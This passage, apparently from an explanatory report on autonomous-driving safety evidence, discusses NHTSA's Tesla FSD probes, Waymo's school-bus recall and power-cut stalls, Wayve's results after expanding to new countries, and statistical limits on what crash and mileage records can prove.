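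Answers to NHTSA's questions would help separate these explanations. For each crash, the agency asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the violation that shows which signals and lane markings the software detected, whether those detections were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. Perception failed if the software misread a red light as green, and planning failed if it detected the red light but planned to go anyway. The agency also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened, because some owners said the car gave no warning of what it was about to do.

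Tesla has needed a lot of time to answer NHTSA's information request. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that a keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. Most of the search results were unrelated to traffic violations, so the 8,313 records are not a count of failures. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) extended the deadline for answers on tests and software changes to 13 April and, by agreement, limited those answers to FSD (Supervised), excluding the earlier Beta. NHTSA later extended the deadline for the crash timelines, in stages, to 17 April.

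NHTSA is reviewing a petition that makes a similar complaint about Tesla's driverless cars, alleging that Robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). The agency puts the number of cars at about 1,000. The right speed in a school zone can depend on the time or on a flashing sign, as well as on the look of the street.

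### Waymo's school buses and the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis, despite their extra sensors and separate path checks, have also failed in situations where the sensors worked.

In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because they could drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The Austin school district, using cameras on its buses, counted about 20 cases that school year and recorded more after Waymo updated the cars. Lidar easily detects a school bus, but the road beside a stopped bus is often empty, so the car has to check for more than collisions. The check must include the rule about school buses, and the car must recognise that the rule applies. In an earlier case in Atlanta, Waymo said the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position, so missing information may have contributed.

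The other failure came on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker before it proceeds, and the cars sent so many requests at once that the answers came late.

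The cars recognised an unusual situation and asked for help, as researchers want a detector of unfamiliar scenes to do, but the help was designed for occasional requests. In a hypothetical case, ten remote workers who each take 30 seconds per request can answer 1,200 an hour. If 1,500 requests arrive in an hour, 300 are still waiting at the end of it, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. A rare event that affects a whole city can overload a system that copes well with the same difficulty at one junction. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

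Waymo's stopped cars blocked streets, but this failure was much less dangerous than driving into a vehicle at speed. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of end-to-end training, since Waymo's system also has a large learned model that generates paths. Waymo's system differs from Tesla's in its sensors, separate checks, limited service area and remote staff, and crash records cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

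### Redactions, inferred causes and uncounted miles

A crash reported with driver assistance engaged may have had another cause. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Law360 calls the system Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance, whereas Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, calls it FSD. In the visibility case, NHTSA's request covers any crash in which FSD was on during the 15 seconds before it, so it can include crashes in which the driver had already taken over.

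It is also unclear whether FSD or Autopilot was on when a Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data confirm only that driver assistance was on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three further deaths in federal records that also don't show which of the two systems was on.

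Tesla often redacts information that would help explain why its cars crashed. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3s that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged, but blacked out the accounts of the crashes, the software version and the system's operating area as confidential business information. The cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, which would be a failure of the network. They may also have stopped by design, because Tesla's software can halt the car if the driver stops responding to warnings. In that case, the fault would be a dangerous choice about how the car should respond to an inattentive driver.

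Failures that a supervising driver corrects in time may never reach these records. If the Florida owner had braked as soon as the car started moving at the red light, there might have been no complaint. Outsiders can learn of a driverless car's mistakes from a bus camera or a blocked street.

Crash reports also leave out drives without a crash. NHTSA selected the nine crashes because visibility was poor, so they don't show that FSD crashes more often in such conditions. Suppose that FSD had 100 crashes in total, nine of them in glare, fog or dust. Its crash rate in those conditions would be about three times its rate in clear conditions if they made up 3% of its distance, but only a little more than half the clear-condition rate if they made up 15%. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage with FSD engaged, but not for a breakdown by visibility, so even a complete answer would not show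 whether FSD crashes more often when visibility is poor.

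## Fleet records and moves to new cities and countries

Fleet records include the miles on which nothing went wrong. When a company takes a driving model to a new country, the records can also show how much worse the model drives there and how quickly local training helps. But companies choose which figures to release and rarely say how they measured them.

### Wayve in the United States, Germany and Japan

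Wayve's model learned to drive in Britain, and the company began testing it in the United States in late October 2024. At first it drove "zero-shot", meaning without any training data from the new country. Wayve then added American recordings to the training data in stages. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports Wayve's results for each stage, and Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US* reprints the company's press release. All the figures in the table come from Wayve.

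| Move | New data | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|
| Britain to the United States | None | Starting point |
| Same | 100 hours | 5 times the starting point |
| Same | 500 hours, collected over eight weeks | 40 times the starting point, close to the British level |
| Britain and the United States to Germany | None | 3 times the American starting point |
| One type of car to another | 100 hours from the new car | 8 times better than before |

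Neither account explains what Wayve measured. If Wayve measured the distance between interventions, and used the same measure for all the figures, the model initially did very badly abroad. A car that went 40 miles between interventions in Britain would have gone about one mile in the United States and about three in Germany before local training. The German result, which EV Magazine calls impressive, would be less than a tenth of the British level.

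Wayve's model became eight times better when its American data grew from 100 to 500 hours, whereas in NVIDIA's scaling experiment each extra hour improved the model less than the one before. Wayve's model probably had a few big gaps, such as keeping to the right, and 500 hours were enough to fill them. Wayve also tested specific American driving skills away from public roads, including four-way stops, right turns on red and merging from short on-ramps. Pass rates rose significantly as the American data grew from 10 to 500 hours.

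Wayve attributes the better start in Germany to more varied training data. This is plausible because Germans drive on the right, which the model had already learned to do in America. The company also reports that a model trained on British and American recordings had a lower error on German recordings than a model trained on less varied data. But the German tests came later, perhaps with a better model, and on different roads. A fair comparison would run both versions of the model on the same German routes.

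The Japanese figures are harder to interpret. EVMagz reports that Wayve doubled its performance within a month of arriving, using 1% local data, and within three months had a single global model with 2% Japanese data. Wayve gives only the percentages, not the size of the data set, so the amount of Japanese data it used is unclear. According to UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025), the doubling was on the company's internal metric.

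The global model improved by 275% in Japan, 210% in the United States, 190% in Germany and 150% in Britain. Japanese recordings can hardly explain most of the British gain, so the model must have improved for other reasons too. If those reasons helped equally everywhere, the part specific to Japan would be a factor of only $3.75/2.5=1.5$, since performance rose to 3.75 times its earlier level in Japan and 2.5 times in Britain.

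### Ninety cities with one model

Wayve then drove one model through 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining it for any of them. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas. The routes included hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps, highways in Montana during storms and the back streets of Yokohama.

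Wayve already had data from most of these cities. Its test fleet had never driven in 62% of them, but for 47% of the cities the company had some recordings from carmakers or other partners. It had no earlier data for 14%, or about 13 cities. Even those may have resembled places in the training data, because Wayve's own fleets record in London, the San Francisco Bay Area, Stuttgart and Tokyo. The roadshow later grew to more than 500 cities, and Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, describes the training data as spanning more than 70 countries. A city can therefore be new to the model even though its signs, lane markings and driving habits are familiar.

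On the roadshow, the model drove in all these places with a person ready to take over. Wayve's account does not include how often that person did. A car can cross a city even if it needs help every five minutes. Without intervention rates for both the 13 cities with no earlier data and the well-recorded ones, the roadshow doesn't show how much unfamiliar places worsened the driving.

On 3 September 2026, Wayve launched rides with Uber anywhere in its home city of London except the airports. The rides still have a human supervisor (Wayve, 2026).

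### Tesla in China and Europe

Tesla faced a harder version of the same problem in China because it could not freely train on its cars' recordings. On an earnings call in January 2025, Musk said that China barred Tesla from sending the video abroad and that the US government barred it from training the network in China. Tesla instead used public internet videos of Chinese streets, along with simulation. Musk singled out bus lanes as a difficulty because cars may use them only at certain hours, and drivers caught on camera in them at other times are fined automatically.

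Tesla released city-street driving software to some Chinese customers in February 2025. Owners filmed cars entering bus and bicycle lanes and running red lights, and some drivers collected several fines on a single trip. Many of these mistakes involve local rules more than unfamiliar-looking roads. For example, a network that cannot read the sign cannot detect that a clear, empty lane is reserved for buses until seven o'clock. In March, after Chinese authorities tightened the rules on software updates for driver assistance, Tesla paused a free trial of the software to wait for regulatory approval. It also dropped "FSD" from the product's Chinese name.

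Teslas did better in an outside test that summer. The Chinese car website Dongchedi closed a stretch of motorway and put 36 models with driver assistance through six dangerous situations, such as an unlit roadworks site at night. The two Teslas passed five of the six, and no other car passed more. Musk said they did this without local training data, although in January he had described training on the internet videos.

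The two results are compatible because avoiding a stopped lorry takes much the same skill in Shanghai as in Texas, while bus lane rules differ. But neither source is enough to estimate a failure rate, since owners' videos overrepresent mistakes and one pass or failure per situation is a small sample.

In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle or system before it can be sold. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator steps in if it finds a defect. Popa reports that the Dutch authority approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. Tesla had said in November 2025 that it would also seek an EU exemption for features the regulation did not yet cover. To get an exemption, the applicant must show at least an equivalent level of safety, and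 a national approval under this procedure applies only in that country unless others accept it. In September, Popa reported that an EU-wide vote was expected in October.

A network trained mostly in America encounters more roundabouts, trams and cyclists in Europe. Many old streets there are too narrow for two cars to pass, and traffic from the right usually has priority at unmarked junctions. Before the approval, Tesla said that it had driven more than a million kilometres in internal tests across 17 European countries, but that figure came without an intervention rate. The Dutch authority's safety review could have provided independent evidence of how the network performed, but the authority sealed it at Tesla's request on grounds of commercial secrecy.

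### How much 380,000 clean miles can show

On Tesla's second-quarter earnings call in July 2026, Elluswamy reported "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. Tesla did not define "notable". Elluswamy said that in the incidents Tesla had reported, other road users had hit its stationary cars. The software could still be partly at fault in such incidents, since a car can cause a crash by stopping in the wrong place.

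Suppose that notable incidents happen independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The probability of having none in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this probability is 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda m}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{m}\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

With $m=380{,}000$, the limit is one incident per 127,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but this record can't establish that.

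Ordinary drivers would often have a clean record over the same distance. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, uses US figures for 2013 of 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At those rates, average drivers covering 380,000 miles would have a 49% chance of no reported crash, 75% of no reported injury and 99.6% of no death.

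The miles also came from a narrow set of places. The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* reports that service was often limited to outlying areas. It also reports that paying customers had travelled a total of 2.5 million miles, so 85% of that was with a safety monitor in the car. Tesla spoke of six cities in two states, but the shareholder update quoted by EVWire dates the first unsupervised rides in Miami, Orlando and Tampa to July, the month of the call. Orlando and Tampa had joined only the day before the call. Nearly all the miles must therefore have come from Texas.

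By the end of September, the total had reached almost 3.2 million driverless kilometres (about two million miles), five times the July total. If that record were also free of notable incidents, the limit would improve to about one incident per 660,000 miles.

### Why deaths take so many miles to measure

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to deaths. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers did, a fleet would have to cover

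$$m=\frac{\ln 20}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. If one death occurred on the way, the distance required would rise to about 435 million miles, even if the cars were in fact much safer than people.

Estimating the rate directly takes even longer. The random error in a count of $n$ independent events is roughly $\sqrt n$, so estimating a rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about $(1.96/0.2)^2\approx 96$ events. At the human death rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive.

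Large fleets cover distance much faster than a hundred cars, but their software also changes. Miles driven by one version are good evidence about the next only if the new version is at least as safe, and a retrained end-to-end network may handle some scenes worse. Researchers therefore also count more frequent events, such as injuries and airbag deployments. These provide evidence sooner, but how they relate to deaths may differ between software and human drivers. For example, a network that almost never hits other cars at low speed could still fail to stop for a lorry across a motorway.

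### Tesla's 25-fold claim

Tesla claimed that version 15 of FSD improves its critical intervention rate 25-fold, but did not give an absolute rate. Faisal cites Electrek's estimate that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions for version 15, which implies about 2,000 miles for the previous version.

Fifty thousand miles between interventions is around four years of driving for an average American. That would be very good for a supervised system, but whether it is enough for a driverless one depends on what share of the interventions prevent a crash. If one in ten does, v15 without a driver would crash about every 500,000 miles, close to the 526,000 miles per reported crash in Kalra and Paddock's figures. If half do, it would crash about every 100,000 miles.

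Tesla published the claim as the first customers were receiving the software, so the claim can't be based on their driving. It must come from internal road tests, simulation, replayed recordings or a mix of these, and each has its own bias. Replays of old failures, for example, make a network look better than it is if it has since trained on them. Road tests could have supplied enough data. A reasonably exact estimate needs 96 interventions. At one per 50,000 miles, that takes 4.8 million miles of driving, which 500 test cars could cover in about seven weeks at 200 miles a day each.

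Early reviews can't settle the question. Nedelea describes a drive of roughly 25 minutes in which the reviewer Sawyer Merritt found v15 more cautious around pedestrians than v14. The car braked for a running person before Merritt noticed them. If that drive was 15 miles long and v14 needed a critical intervention every 2,000 miles, v14 would have had a better than 99% chance of completing it without one.

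### Waymo's crash-rate studies

Waymo has by far the largest driverless record. Smart Cities Dive puts it at 220 million miles by March 2026, almost 580 times Tesla's total from July but still short of 275 million. At the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, we would expect about 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles.

Waymo's evidence is strong for less severe crashes. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo have published two comparisons with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million driverless miles, over which the cars had about 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. The second, from 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and separated the crashes by type. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% rarer than for human drivers, and injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions were 96%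 rarer. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% rarer, but there were so few that the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%.

The human crash rate in such a comparison must be calculated as carefully as the robot's, because crash rates are higher on city streets than on motorways and vary between districts of the same city. Kusano and colleagues therefore used human crashes from the cities where Waymo operates, left out motorways, and gave more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drove most. They also corrected for minor crashes that people never report to the police. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to NHTSA, which publishes the reports, so outsiders can check much of Waymo's crash count.

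These studies are much weaker evidence about end-to-end networks, because Waymo's extra sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and path checks could each have prevented crashes that a camera-only network would have had. Waymo also chooses its operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars drive. Most of the miles in both studies were driven in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, where snow is rare or absent, and the company can suspend service in bad conditions. The low crash rate therefore shows that a driverless system can be much safer than people in a domain its developer knows well. The studies did not measure how safe a supervised Tesla would be on an unfamiliar mountain road in sleet.

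### What an average per mile can hide

Like the average loss in training, an average per mile can hide poor performance in a rare condition. Suppose that a fleet drives 10 million miles with each version of some software, 1% of it in snow, and that interventions fall by the factor that Tesla claims. The numbers for snow below are invented:

| | Miles | Interventions, old version | Interventions, new version | Improvement |
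|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 100,000 | 150 | 150 | None |
| Everything else | 9,900,000 | 4,850 | 50 | 97-fold |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 5,000 | 200 | 25-fold |

The new version is 25 times better on average but no better in snow, where it still needs help every 670 miles. A driver in Florida would find the software nearly perfect, while a driver in Norway might notice little change in January. Drivers who learned to trust it in summer would also be less prepared for the first snowfall.

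A fleet's average incident rate can improve without any change in the software. If a robotaxi company expands from a crowded city centre into quiet suburbs, its incidents per mile will fall because the suburban streets are easier to drive. Expanding into a harder city can likewise hide a real improvement in the software.

Drivers' choices also bias the records of supervised cars. Many people switch the system off in heavy rain or at a junction where it has scared them before, so the miles recorded with it on are easier than their driving as a whole. Suppose people and the software both have one crash per million miles in fair weather and five in storms. If 10% of human driving but only 1% of the software's is in storms, people will have 1.4 crashes per million miles overall and the software 1.04. The software will appear 26% safer, although the two are equally safe in the same weather.

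Intervention rates also depend on the driver. A nervous driver may take over sooner than an experienced one, so if owners become more relaxed over the years, interventions will fall even if the software stays the same. A company can correct for this by replaying each intervention in simulation to estimate what the car would have done, but that estimate depends on the simulator.

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if fleet records listed miles, interventions and crashes separately for rain, snow, fog and low sun, for day and night, and for each region and type of road. Separating software versions would also show whether a new one had become worse anywhere. Comparing the same road in different weather would come close to simulator tests in which researchers change one factor at a time. Comparing a newly opened country with an old one, month by month, would show how far performance falls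 on arrival and how quickly it recovers. Wayve's multiples give only a rough indication of this.

Measuring how often a car needs help in rare conditions takes a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car needs a critical intervention in fog no more than once per 50,000 miles, a company would need about 150,000 miles in fog without one, or 15 million miles in total if fog makes up 1% of the distance. Tesla's European customers have driven more than enough, with about 100 million supervised miles. If 1% of those were in fog, Tesla already has about a million miles from which to calculate the rate.
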